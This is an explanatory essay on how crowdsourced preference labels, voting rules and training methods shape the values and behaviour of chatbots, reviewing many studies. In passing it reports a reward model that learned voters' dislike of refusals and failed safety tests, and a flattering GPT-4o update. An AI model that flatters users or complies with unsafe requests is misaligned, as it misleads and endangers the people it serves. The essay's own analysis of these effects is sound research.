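Going against the majority can be reasonable. In the colour example, red is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five, so red is easy to defend if one answer has to serve all five. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates, and suggests that this may partly explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average".

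The drawback is that an answer can win without anyone liking it much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary comes first under the Borda count, although its average value is the lowest. It wins only 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, but training would still push the model towards it.

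Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, without restrictions on people's preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. The Borda count still produces a ranking in these cases, though possibly with ties. The same paper cites a more favourable result for RLHF, that it follows the majority if each comparison has a single annotator. Many datasets are collected this way, but the majority on each comparison is then one person's choice, which is weak evidence of what most people want.

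The right rule may also depend on the question. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) contrasts choosing how best to explain a maths problem with choosing how best to discuss a conspiracy theory. It cites the political theorist Miller, who argued in 1992 that the Borda count often works well but that key decisions about values might demand majority rule. An explanation that nearly everyone can follow is a sensible target for a maths problem. But a result that depends on which other answers were in the pool is much harder to justify when the question is whether a chatbot should discuss a conspiracy theory at all.

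Developers could make that choice without collecting a different kind of label. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that several voting rules need only the share of people who prefer each answer in a pair. One is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes. A developer could train a model to predict those shares, then apply the Borda count to questions of style and the Copeland rule to questions about values. Under the Copeland rule, the answer with the Pell Grant information would still lose, because 80% of students prefer the answer without it.

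## Whether the distortions reach the trained model

A distorted reward model affects users only if it changes what the language model writes, and there is less evidence about the later stages of training than the earlier ones. The evidence is strongest for labels, because researchers have changed the layout or the annotators while keeping the items fixed, and found that the labels changed. For reward models, the evidence consists of proofs about idealised data and a fair number of experiments. Only a few experiments have tested language models trained on the labels, and most used models far smaller than the leading ones. Outsiders can observe how commercial assistants behave but can't trace that behaviour to particular labels.

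Evidence about one training step doesn't show what happens at the next. Buyl and colleagues, for example, found that reward models copied annotators' priorities better than the language models trained with those reward models did.

### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how people's ratings affect the language models trained on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five criteria: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings on a 5-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases, though a difference could be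 as small as that between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The table shows the statistically significant differences between groups.

| Group | Compared with | Criterion | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
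| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower |

The paper describes the first result as men rating answers "18% less toxic", which makes the gap sound larger than it is. If half of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that 45% of men did. The researchers also tested 70 such differences, so three or four would probably have looked significant by chance. Seven looked significant, and some of the weaker ones may be flukes.

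The researchers then used DPO to train seven publicly available models on one group's ratings at a time. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The two groups in each pair supplied equal numbers of ratings. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to score the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and to classify whether each answer was emotionally aware.

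| Comparison of training data | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings rather than men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White participants' ratings rather than Black participants' | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |

These effects are small. The second means that about 5 more answers in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. Its direction may seem odd, since conservatives had given higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals had. This may be because generous annotators accept answers that stricter ones would reject, so their ratings change the model less.

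That doesn't make the stricter standard right, because GPT-4o mini's scores may just be closer to liberal and White participants' standard of emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whose standard the scores reflect. A fairer test would be to ask Black participants whether the model trained on Black participants' ratings seemed more emotionally aware.

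These effects may also come from the particular people who took part rather than from the groups they belong to. All seven models learned from the same people, so comparing the models doesn't show how much the results would vary with different annotators. Only 138 participants were Black, which gives at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Agreement within groups was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity, so another 138 people might have produced a noticeably different model. Training on two randomly chosen groups of the same size would have shown how large a difference to expect by chance, but the experiment didn't include this.

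### Keeping more ratings or keeping more detail

Ali and colleagues also trained the seven models on different versions of everyone's toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each version changed toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, 5 points | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to 3 points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to 2 points | −0.198 |
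| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The paper emphasises that the 5-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than the 2-point scale, and that keeping all ratings reduced it about 53% more than taking a majority vote. In absolute terms, the differences are 0.044 and 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, both larger than the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

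But keeping all the ratings also meant keeping more data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, and any rule that gives each answer one label leaves at most 1,761. Requiring unanimity would leave only about 260, which probably explains much of its poor result. The 2-point version also dropped every neutral rating. Each training comparison paired a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one, so a shorter scale would create more ties and leave fewer comparisons.

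Averaging the ratings is a better test because it leaves as many labels as majority vote does. It reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote did, and almost as much as keeping every rating, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

Preserving disagreement doesn't explain it either, because an average also hides disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. A more likely reason is that majority vote works badly when three people choose among five options. All three can easily give different ratings, and the researchers broke such ties at random. In those cases, majority vote amounts to picking one person's rating, and the two methods did produce similar results.

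This is good evidence against using majority vote on a fine scale with few annotators, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that disagreement itself is a safety signal. A model can become less toxic by learning what nearly everyone dislikes, so the toxicity score doesn't measure whether the model learned any minority's view.

The effects would probably be smaller in a commercial assistant. The answers came from an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety training, and some of its instructions were to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. The seven models the researchers trained were also uncensored. Training can reduce toxicity much more in models like these than in an assistant that already declines to insult people. The prompts were all about gender, so the results may not carry over to other subjects.

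The training method mattered more than the choice of group, and the same human judgements can have a strong effect on a model or almost none depending on the method. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above the average, lowered it by only 0.020.

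### Why random errors do less harm than shared ones

Training can still work when many labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and chatbot conversations. They treated a much larger reward model's scores as the truth, added a chosen share of errors to the resulting comparisons, and trained the small model on them with DPO. They then measured how often its answers beat those it had written before training.

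Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time. Below an error rate of 30%, another 10 percentage points of errors reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. At 50%, where the labels contained no information, training made the model slightly worse.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a share p of careful annotators would choose answer A, and a random share n of all labels is then reversed. The share of labels for A becomes:

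share for A = 0.5 + (1 − 2n)(p − 0.5)

If p is 80%, reversing 30% of the labels leaves A with 62%, and reversing 45% leaves it with 53%. A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. But the number of labels needed to detect its lead grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2n)², where n is the error rate. That is about 6 times as many labels at an error rate of 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. With a fixed amount of data, errors therefore do little harm when they are rare and much more as the error rate approaches 50%.

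Suppose that 5% of comparisons involve a justified refusal, and that annotators choose the wrong answer in 80% of those and make no mistakes elsewhere. The overall error rate is only 4%, which would hardly matter if the errors were random. But the model would learn that justified refusals are bad, and more labels from the same annotators would reinforce that error.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of labelling error: random reversals, errors that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and errors caused by imprecise scores. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. None of them imitated annotators who consistently favour one kind of answer, for example because a confident tone makes them overlook its mistakes. The larger reward model had also learned from human comparisons, so the experiment treated any bias those annotators shared as correct. The results are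 therefore reassuring about careless errors, but they don't show how much harm shared biases do.

Random errors can matter more in other settings. In *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis on simulated control tasks, Páez Franco (2024) reversed a random 25% of preferences. This did significant harm except in the easiest task, balancing a pendulum, when the system asked for the comparisons it was most uncertain about. These tasks are very different from writing text, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots, but they are a reason not to treat Gao and colleagues' figures as general limits.

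### What preference datasets reward

Shared leanings do appear in real preference data, and at least one has reached a reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven public datasets without deciding in advance what to look for:

1. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, such as one using bullet points.
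2. A language model described each difference in words, and the researchers kept the descriptions that also fitted new examples.
3. They estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

On average, these differences captured 67% of a reward model's advantage over guessing. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
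|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Gives a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
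| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Voters on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, voted against refusals, while the annotators behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF data favored refusing violent and illegal requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on conflicting preferences about safety.

Movva and colleagues trained a small Llama reward model on the LMArena votes to see whether it would learn the voters' dislike of refusals. It picked the right answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the votes on up to 1,000 pairs where one answer most clearly refused and the other was typically unsafe. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other abilities.

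This is strong evidence that a consistent leaning in the labels can reach a reward model, but it doesn't show that dividing up the work caused the leaning. LMArena's voters write their own prompts and know what they want, so they have the context that a paid annotator lacks. Whether their votes were errors also depends on the developer's policy. Few developers would want a model to help with crimes, but one that allowed sexual role-play might consider some of those votes correct.

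The result for sustainability is closer to the problem of isolated comparisons. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Someone who wanted ordinary travel tips may instead have rejected an answer about eco-friendly hotels because it was off topic. Her label doesn't record that reason, so a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even where the user had asked about it. The researchers warn about this but did not test whether it happens.

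An earlier audit, *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), provides much less information about what annotators reward. It sorted the texts in three datasets by the human value each expressed. The researchers labelled 6,501 texts by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. In HH-RLHF, about two thirds of the texts expressed knowledge and information seeking, while under 2% expressed justice and rights. The researchers worry that models trained on such data will handle questions of justice poorly.

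But a reward model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and the audit found almost no difference in their values. Knowledge was the main value in 33.84% of chosen texts and 33.71% of rejected ones, and justice and rights in 1.76% of both. The audit therefore mainly shows what people talked about. Even the similarity is hard to interpret, because the classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are identical until the last reply, so the classifier must often have read the same words twice.

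### Which stage of training sets a model's views

The similarity between chosen and rejected answers may limit how much annotators can change a model's values. Before developers train a model on comparisons, they usually train it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined which stage has more influence on the views a model expresses. They took 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and put them to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

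Imitation changed the models' answers quickly. When one Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, reaching about that level in the first tenth of training. When the same model learned from Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples, the probability of a neutral answer barely increased, while that of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. In both cases, another language model had written the example answers, so that model's stance may have mattered more than any annotator's.

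The researchers conclude that the comparisons that followed did little to change these views, but their figures are more mixed. The table shows the change in each stance's probability, in percentage points, from training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. PPO is the standard method with a separate reward model, and SimPO is a simplified method related to DPO.

| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
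|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, supportive | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration, opposed | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Climate change, supportive | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate change, opposed | −1 | +10 | −3 |

A rise of 27 points isn't negligible. The training method also affected the direction of the change. On climate change, the same comparisons made the model more supportive under PPO and SimPO but more opposed under DPO, so no one could have predicted the direction from the labels alone.

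According to Bhatia and colleagues, comparisons have a smaller effect because the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets usually express very similar values, so the labels provide little signal for changing a model's values. When the researchers built comparisons between answers that expressed different values, training on them could reshape the models' views. Their explanation fits the evidence from Zhang and colleagues that the answers annotators see rarely express traditional values.

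If both answers in a pair take the same view of immigration, a careless or biased label can't teach the model a different one. This is the best argument against the idea that annotation errors determine a model's values. It also means that careful annotators can't correct a slant the model learned in the imitation stage. The argument applies less to tone, caution and refusals, where the two answers often differ.

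Training on data designed to express particular values can clearly affect the values a model expresses. Agarwal (2026) reports in *PLURAL* that training on a dataset derived from a survey of values brought models closer to the cultural profiles of particular countries, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives. In blind tests, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values.

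### What finished models can and can't reveal

The broadest evidence about leading models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the models' answers vary much less than people's preferences do. We would expect this if training pooled many people's judgements into a single standard, but it could also result from the text the models first learned from, the example answers they imitated, or principles written by the developer. Bhatia and colleagues point out that comparing a finished model with opinion surveys gives little insight into when or why it acquired its views.

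To separate these causes, a researcher would need versions of the model from before and after each stage, every label, and a record of who gave it. She could then leave out one group of annotators, repeat the training and see what changed. Developers may have all of this, but they don't publish it for their leading models, so outsiders have to run such experiments on small models and public datasets.

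Scaling up from those experiments is risky, partly because later training can amplify a small bias. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result of RLHF gives each answer a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a tactful answer to a blunt one. The Bradley-Terry scores then differ by 0.41. If the model originally wrote each answer equally often, it would end up choosing the tactful one this often:

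| Strength of the penalty (β) | Tactful answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always behaves the way a modest majority of annotators prefer. Real training may stop well before this point, so the table shows how large the effect could become rather than its usual size.

Later stages can also hide a bias. If a reward model scores refusals too low, a developer might correct the language model by training it to refuse a list of dangerous requests. The model would then pass ordinary safety tests, but it might still be too compliant with requests that weren't on the list. An outsider can't tell from a passed test whether the annotators' labels were sound or a later stage hid the problem.

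## Ways of collecting and using feedback that keep more information

Developers can do more about these distortions than outsiders can, because they decide what to record about each judgement and how to use it. The easiest remedies add back information about who gave a label and how firmly they held the view. Others change whose preferences the model learns. The most laborious replace quick comparisons with discussions or interviews.

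### Keeping more about each label

Recording an anonymous code for each annotator takes almost no effort. Without one, a developer can't tell whether 30 votes for blunt answers came from 30 people or from one. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 review in which only a few datasets with separate labels included any information about annotators' identities, though researchers have released more since. Recording each label's batch also helps, because annotators tire and instructions change. None of the datasets Maurer and colleagues assessed included this information.

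A short questionnaire can record annotators' age, politics or religion, but it creates a privacy risk. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) warns that someone could link supposedly anonymous records to real people and expose details such as their sexual orientation.

Showing annotators some of their earlier pairs again uses one label per repeat without adding a new pair, but it can change how the developer uses the other labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used repeats to decide which labels to leave out of its tests.

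Asking annotators for reasons takes longer. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had annotators justify each choice in one or two sentences. Annotators can be wrong about what caused their choices, so *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes recording how they read, including estimates of how long they look at each word. This could show that an annotator never finished reading the answer she rejected, which she is unlikely to mention in writing.

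### More pairs or more judges

Having several people judge the same pair uses up the budget faster. Suppose a developer can afford 100,000 labels:

| Design | Different pairs covered | Times two people's labels can be compared | Times one person judges a pair again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 pairs judged once | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 pairs judged by five people | 20,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 75,000 pairs judged once, 4,000 judged by five people, and 5,000 repeats | 79,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 |

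If annotators share a standard and make random mistakes, a reward model usually learns more when each pair is judged once than when fewer pairs are judged several times. With an error rate of n, a label is worth roughly (1 − 2n)² of an error-free one. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, 100,000 single labels are worth about 16,000 error-free labels. Grouping the same number of labels into 20,000 majority votes of five makes each result right 83.7% of the time, but together they are worth about 9,100 error-free labels. Training on all five labels separately keeps the information that voting discards, but still covers a fifth as many pairs.

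Spreading labels over more items also worked better in experiments on related tasks. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict how panels would label items in three datasets about emotion. Spreading the labels worked better at all 15 budget settings, significantly so at 14. Extra labels on an item improved predictions, but the second added only 32 to 38% as much as the first.

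By contrast, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends more labels per item as an efficient way to get statistically significant results when comparing AI systems. Its measures depend on how much people's answers vary, which a single label per item can't show. So the best design depends on whether the developer wants to cover many pairs or learn how people differ.

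The mixed design in the table is a sensible compromise for most developers. If the repeats come from many annotators, 5,000 would be enough to estimate, to within about 1.3 percentage points, how often people make the same choice again. The pairs with five judges would show how often different people disagree. Together, these results would let developers separate passing noise from lasting disagreement on average, but not for any particular pair.

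Maurer and colleagues worry that demands for many labels per item could shut out research groups with little money. They suggest studying existing datasets first to find the kinds of items where extra labels would help most.

### Choosing whose judgements count

Once labels are linked to annotators, a developer can decide openly whose judgements a model should follow. Gordon and colleagues showed how to do this with 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators gave about 31 ratings each and answered questions about their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. Jury learning works as follows:

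1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, her earlier ratings and the ratings of people in the same groups.
2. The developer describes a jury, usually of twelve, such as six women and six men.
3. Software draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each one.
4. The median of those averages becomes the verdict.

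Suppose the women would each rate a comment 2, the men would each rate it 0.5, and an average of 1 or more counts as toxic. A jury of three women and nine men averages 0.875 and accepts the comment. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.25 and rejects it, although nobody's predicted rating has changed.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their anonymous codes had an error of 0.81, so the codes contributed more than the demographic questions.

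Gordon and colleagues then asked content moderators to design juries for an online community. The share of non-White members in the 16 juries they analysed was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on those comments and 37.2% on the rest. Some verdicts may have changed because of the different model rather than the choice of jury. The experiment also can't show that the new verdicts were better, since there is no agreed standard for toxicity.

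Jury learning requires someone to choose the jury, and they can choose badly. The researchers acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist model, and that a company could blame a jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries. These are serious concerns, but jury learning at least makes the choice of jury visible, whereas majority voting in effect uses whichever annotators the developer happened to hire as its jury. In this dataset, 74% of those annotators were White.

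The method can't make up for missing annotators. The test data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, and the software won't form a jury from a group that is too small. For this reason, Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the juror descriptions that moderators requested. They tested the method only on toxicity, though a reward model could use the same approach to predict which of two answers each chosen annotator would prefer.

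### Training for the worst-served group

Instead of choosing a jury, a developer can train a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start by sorting annotators into groups according to their choices. They assign each annotator to whichever of several reward models predicts her choices best, retrain each model on its own annotators' labels, and repeat until the groups stop changing. They then train the language model with this objective:

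max over π of min over u of { E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

π is the language model, u is a group, and r_u(x, y) is the score the group's reward model gives to answer y for prompt x. E is the average over prompts and answers. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, π_ref, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Each training step improves the result for the group that currently has the lowest score.

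Suppose version X of a chatbot scores 9 with the majority and 3 with a minority, while version Y scores 6 and 5. If the majority makes up 80% of users, X has the higher average, 7.8 to 5.8. MaxMin-RLHF selects Y because its lowest score is 5 rather than 3. The rule doesn't depend on group size, so the majority can't outvote a minority. But a very small group with extreme demands could cause the rule to select a version that is worse for everyone else.

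The rule also has the problem that Shirali and colleagues identified, that comparisons can't show who is worst off. Adding 4 to all the minority's scores wouldn't change its predicted choices, but X would then score 9 and 7, Y would score 6 and 9, and the rule would choose X. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that scores are weighted sums of known features. This assumption makes the mathematics well defined, but it doesn't show that a score of 5 means the same satisfaction in both groups.

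Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method, MaxMin-RLHF, with annotators simulated by GPT-4. An ordinary reward model predicted the smaller group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the two groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the other group was ten times as large. Language models trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model 54.5 to 60% of the time when judged by either group's preferences. Models trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data beat it only about 45% of the time when judged by the smaller group's preferences.

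This makes the method look better than it is, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have been trained on groups of equal size. Compared with ordinary training on equal groups, it raised the second group's win rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points. With 50 test prompts, differences that small could be due to chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues varied the minority's share in a similar experiment on film reviews and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a share of about 20% before the two groups reached some kind of parity. The method learns a group's preferences only from that group's labels, so a 1% minority supplies 100 labels out of 10,000. Estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so the error for that minority is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000.

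SharedRep-RLHF learns a common set of features from everyone's labels and then estimates how much each group cares about each feature. The table gives the minority's average score on two tasks. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
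| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was very small, but on the maths task the older method did better once the minority reached 15%, possibly because a group with enough labels of its own gains less from features learned mainly from other people. These experiments used small models and simulated groups, so the 20% figure illustrates the risk of scarce data but does not set a threshold for commercial chatbots.

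Both methods also require more work than a single reward model. *MPO* (2025) notes that MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and updates that take a lot of computation, and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) describes how to find a set of reward functions that suit different groups without knowing how many groups there are or who belongs to each. The developer still has to decide which of those functions to use for whom.

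### Reward models for individuals

Two members of the same group can want different things, so some researchers give each person their own reward model. It would be impractical to train one from scratch for every user. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, instead describe each person as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, which they call prototypes:

person's preferences = w₁ × prototype 1 + … + w_K × prototype K

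Each user's weights on the prototypes can't be negative and must add up to 1. With one prototype for brief answers and one for detailed answers, a user might have weights of 0.7 on brief and 0.3 on detailed. The system learns the prototypes from everyone's comparisons, so a new user only has to supply enough comparisons to estimate her weights.

PAL was tested on a dataset of summaries with two artificial groups of users, one that always preferred longer summaries and one that preferred shorter ones. It predicted known users' choices with 92.8% accuracy. For new users it reached 91.6% after ten comparisons each, while an earlier personalised method reached only about 55%. But the test was easy, because PAL had to learn little more than which group each new user belonged to.

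On real choices between AI-generated images, PAL beat the best earlier method with only one prototype. Chen and colleagues think strict rubrics, along with a few people who supplied much of the data, had made such datasets too uniform. A personalised model can't recover differences that the instructions have removed. PAL also can't represent a new user who falls outside the mixture, such as someone who wants jokes when both prototypes are serious.

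Even accurate personalisation can do harm. A reward model that perfectly predicts a person's choices will also predict her prejudices, and if she prefers answers that blame immigrants for crime, training will produce more such answers. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o showed that what people approve of isn't always good for them. A developer could limit personalisation to matters such as length and tone, and use shared standards for facts and safety. Someone would then have to decide what counts as tone, since how firmly to correct a false belief about vaccines, for example, could be a matter of tone or of substance. Showing people what the model has inferred about them and letting them edit it in words may also help. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tested this approach with about 900 people judging films or moral dilemmas.

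A developer also can't learn what a population thinks from personalisation. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish suiting one user from covering the range of people's views or matching how common each view is. Averages can also mislead here. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A, a model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts the correct overall split of 50–50.

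Checking smaller groups can expose such errors, but the groups quickly become too small for precise estimates. If a developer divides 1,000 respondents evenly by five age bands, two genders and five religions, each of the 50 groups has only 20 people. The estimated share of a group that prefers an answer would then have a standard error of about 11 percentage points when opinion is evenly split.

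A model can also learn the spread of answers directly. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on the shares of Americans who gave each answer to political survey questions. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance between its spread of answers and the real one fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* became worse at creative writing, so the side effects are hard to predict.

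### Discussions, interviews and public principles

A group discussion can bring out information that no label contains, such as a fact that one annotator knows and the others missed. A careful procedure would have annotators judge alone, discuss their reasons and judge again. Keeping both sets of labels would show who changed their mind, but not whether they had learned something or given in to the group.

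Discussion also takes a lot of annotators' time. If a comparison takes one annotator 2 minutes and a five-person discussion takes 10, each discussion uses as much working time as 25 comparisons. A budget for 100,000 comparisons would pay for only 4,000 discussions. That may be worthwhile for contested rules, but not for ordinary choices about style.

Interviews go further by asking people what matters to them before showing them any answers. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a process called moral graph elicitation with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Each person picked one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. A chatbot then asked what they would pay attention to when answering and turned their replies into a "values card".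 Someone who began with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about encouraging the girl to make her own decision without pushing an agenda, while someone who began with religious authority might end up with one about helping her find people with more life experience.

Next, participants read short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew a link between the two values for that situation. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. A value gains more from a link if the value it replaces is highly ranked.

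The process took about 15 minutes per person and produced 85 values and 100 links. About 97% of participants completed a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. In the abortion case, the value most often expressed by women who had faced that decision rose towards the top of the ranking as more people took part. It ranked slightly lower when the researchers simply counted votes.

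These results show that people liked the process, but not that it would improve a model, because the researchers hadn't yet trained one on what it produced. GPT-4 had also written the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) shows that arguments written by language models can shift people's judgements of how plausible an answer is, so some of the agreement may reflect persuasive writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using people's own stories. The process is also slow. Participants spent 125 hours on three requests, and could have made 3,750 comparisons in that time at 2 minutes each.

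Principles written by the public apply more broadly. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's, and the process favoured rules with support across different groups. This gives ordinary people a say over the instructions as well as the labels. But broad support often goes to vague rules, such as that the AI should always do the right thing, and someone must still decide what even a popular rule requires in a particular case. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two such exercises to compare with their own method, and participants in their method gave higher ratings on every question about legitimacy that the researchers considered relevant.

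### AI annotators with full context

Increasingly, an AI model makes that decision. A developer can give an AI annotator the whole conversation, the user's situation, the purpose of the project and a list of written principles. This repairs several effects of dividing the work. If a nurse asks about a painkiller, the AI annotator can judge whether the answer suits a nurse. It also isn't paid a flat rate per task, which can lead human annotators to hurry. Developers can also publish the principles and, after changing one, rerun the same judgements.

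But people still make value choices when they write the principles, and where two principles conflict and the writers haven't ranked them, the judging model has to choose between them. Human annotators would make that choice in different ways. An AI annotator may make it the same way in every comparison, so one model's leaning can spread through the whole dataset. The judging model may also have been trained on human comparisons with the faults described in earlier sections.

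Telling an AI model to play different people doesn't reliably restore the missing variety. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared AI annotators told to label text as particular experts would. Two copies of one model playing different experts tended to agree more than two different models playing the same expert. A developer who runs a hundred personas on one model could therefore mistake that model's opinion for broad agreement.

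The same researchers tested whether AI could replace discussion by giving a model two experts' original labels and having it simulate the conversation in which they settled their differences. The model reached the experts' actual conclusion only about half the time, and describing the experts to it didn't improve the result. The test was preliminary and involved only two experts, but it is a reason not to assume that a simulated debate shows what people would decide.

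The researchers then used models from several companies and directed experts to the cases where the models disagreed. A developer could divide feedback work similarly, with AI annotators handling routine comparisons and people discussing the contested ones. People would still need to check some of the routine cases, because models with similar training can agree on an answer that many people would reject.
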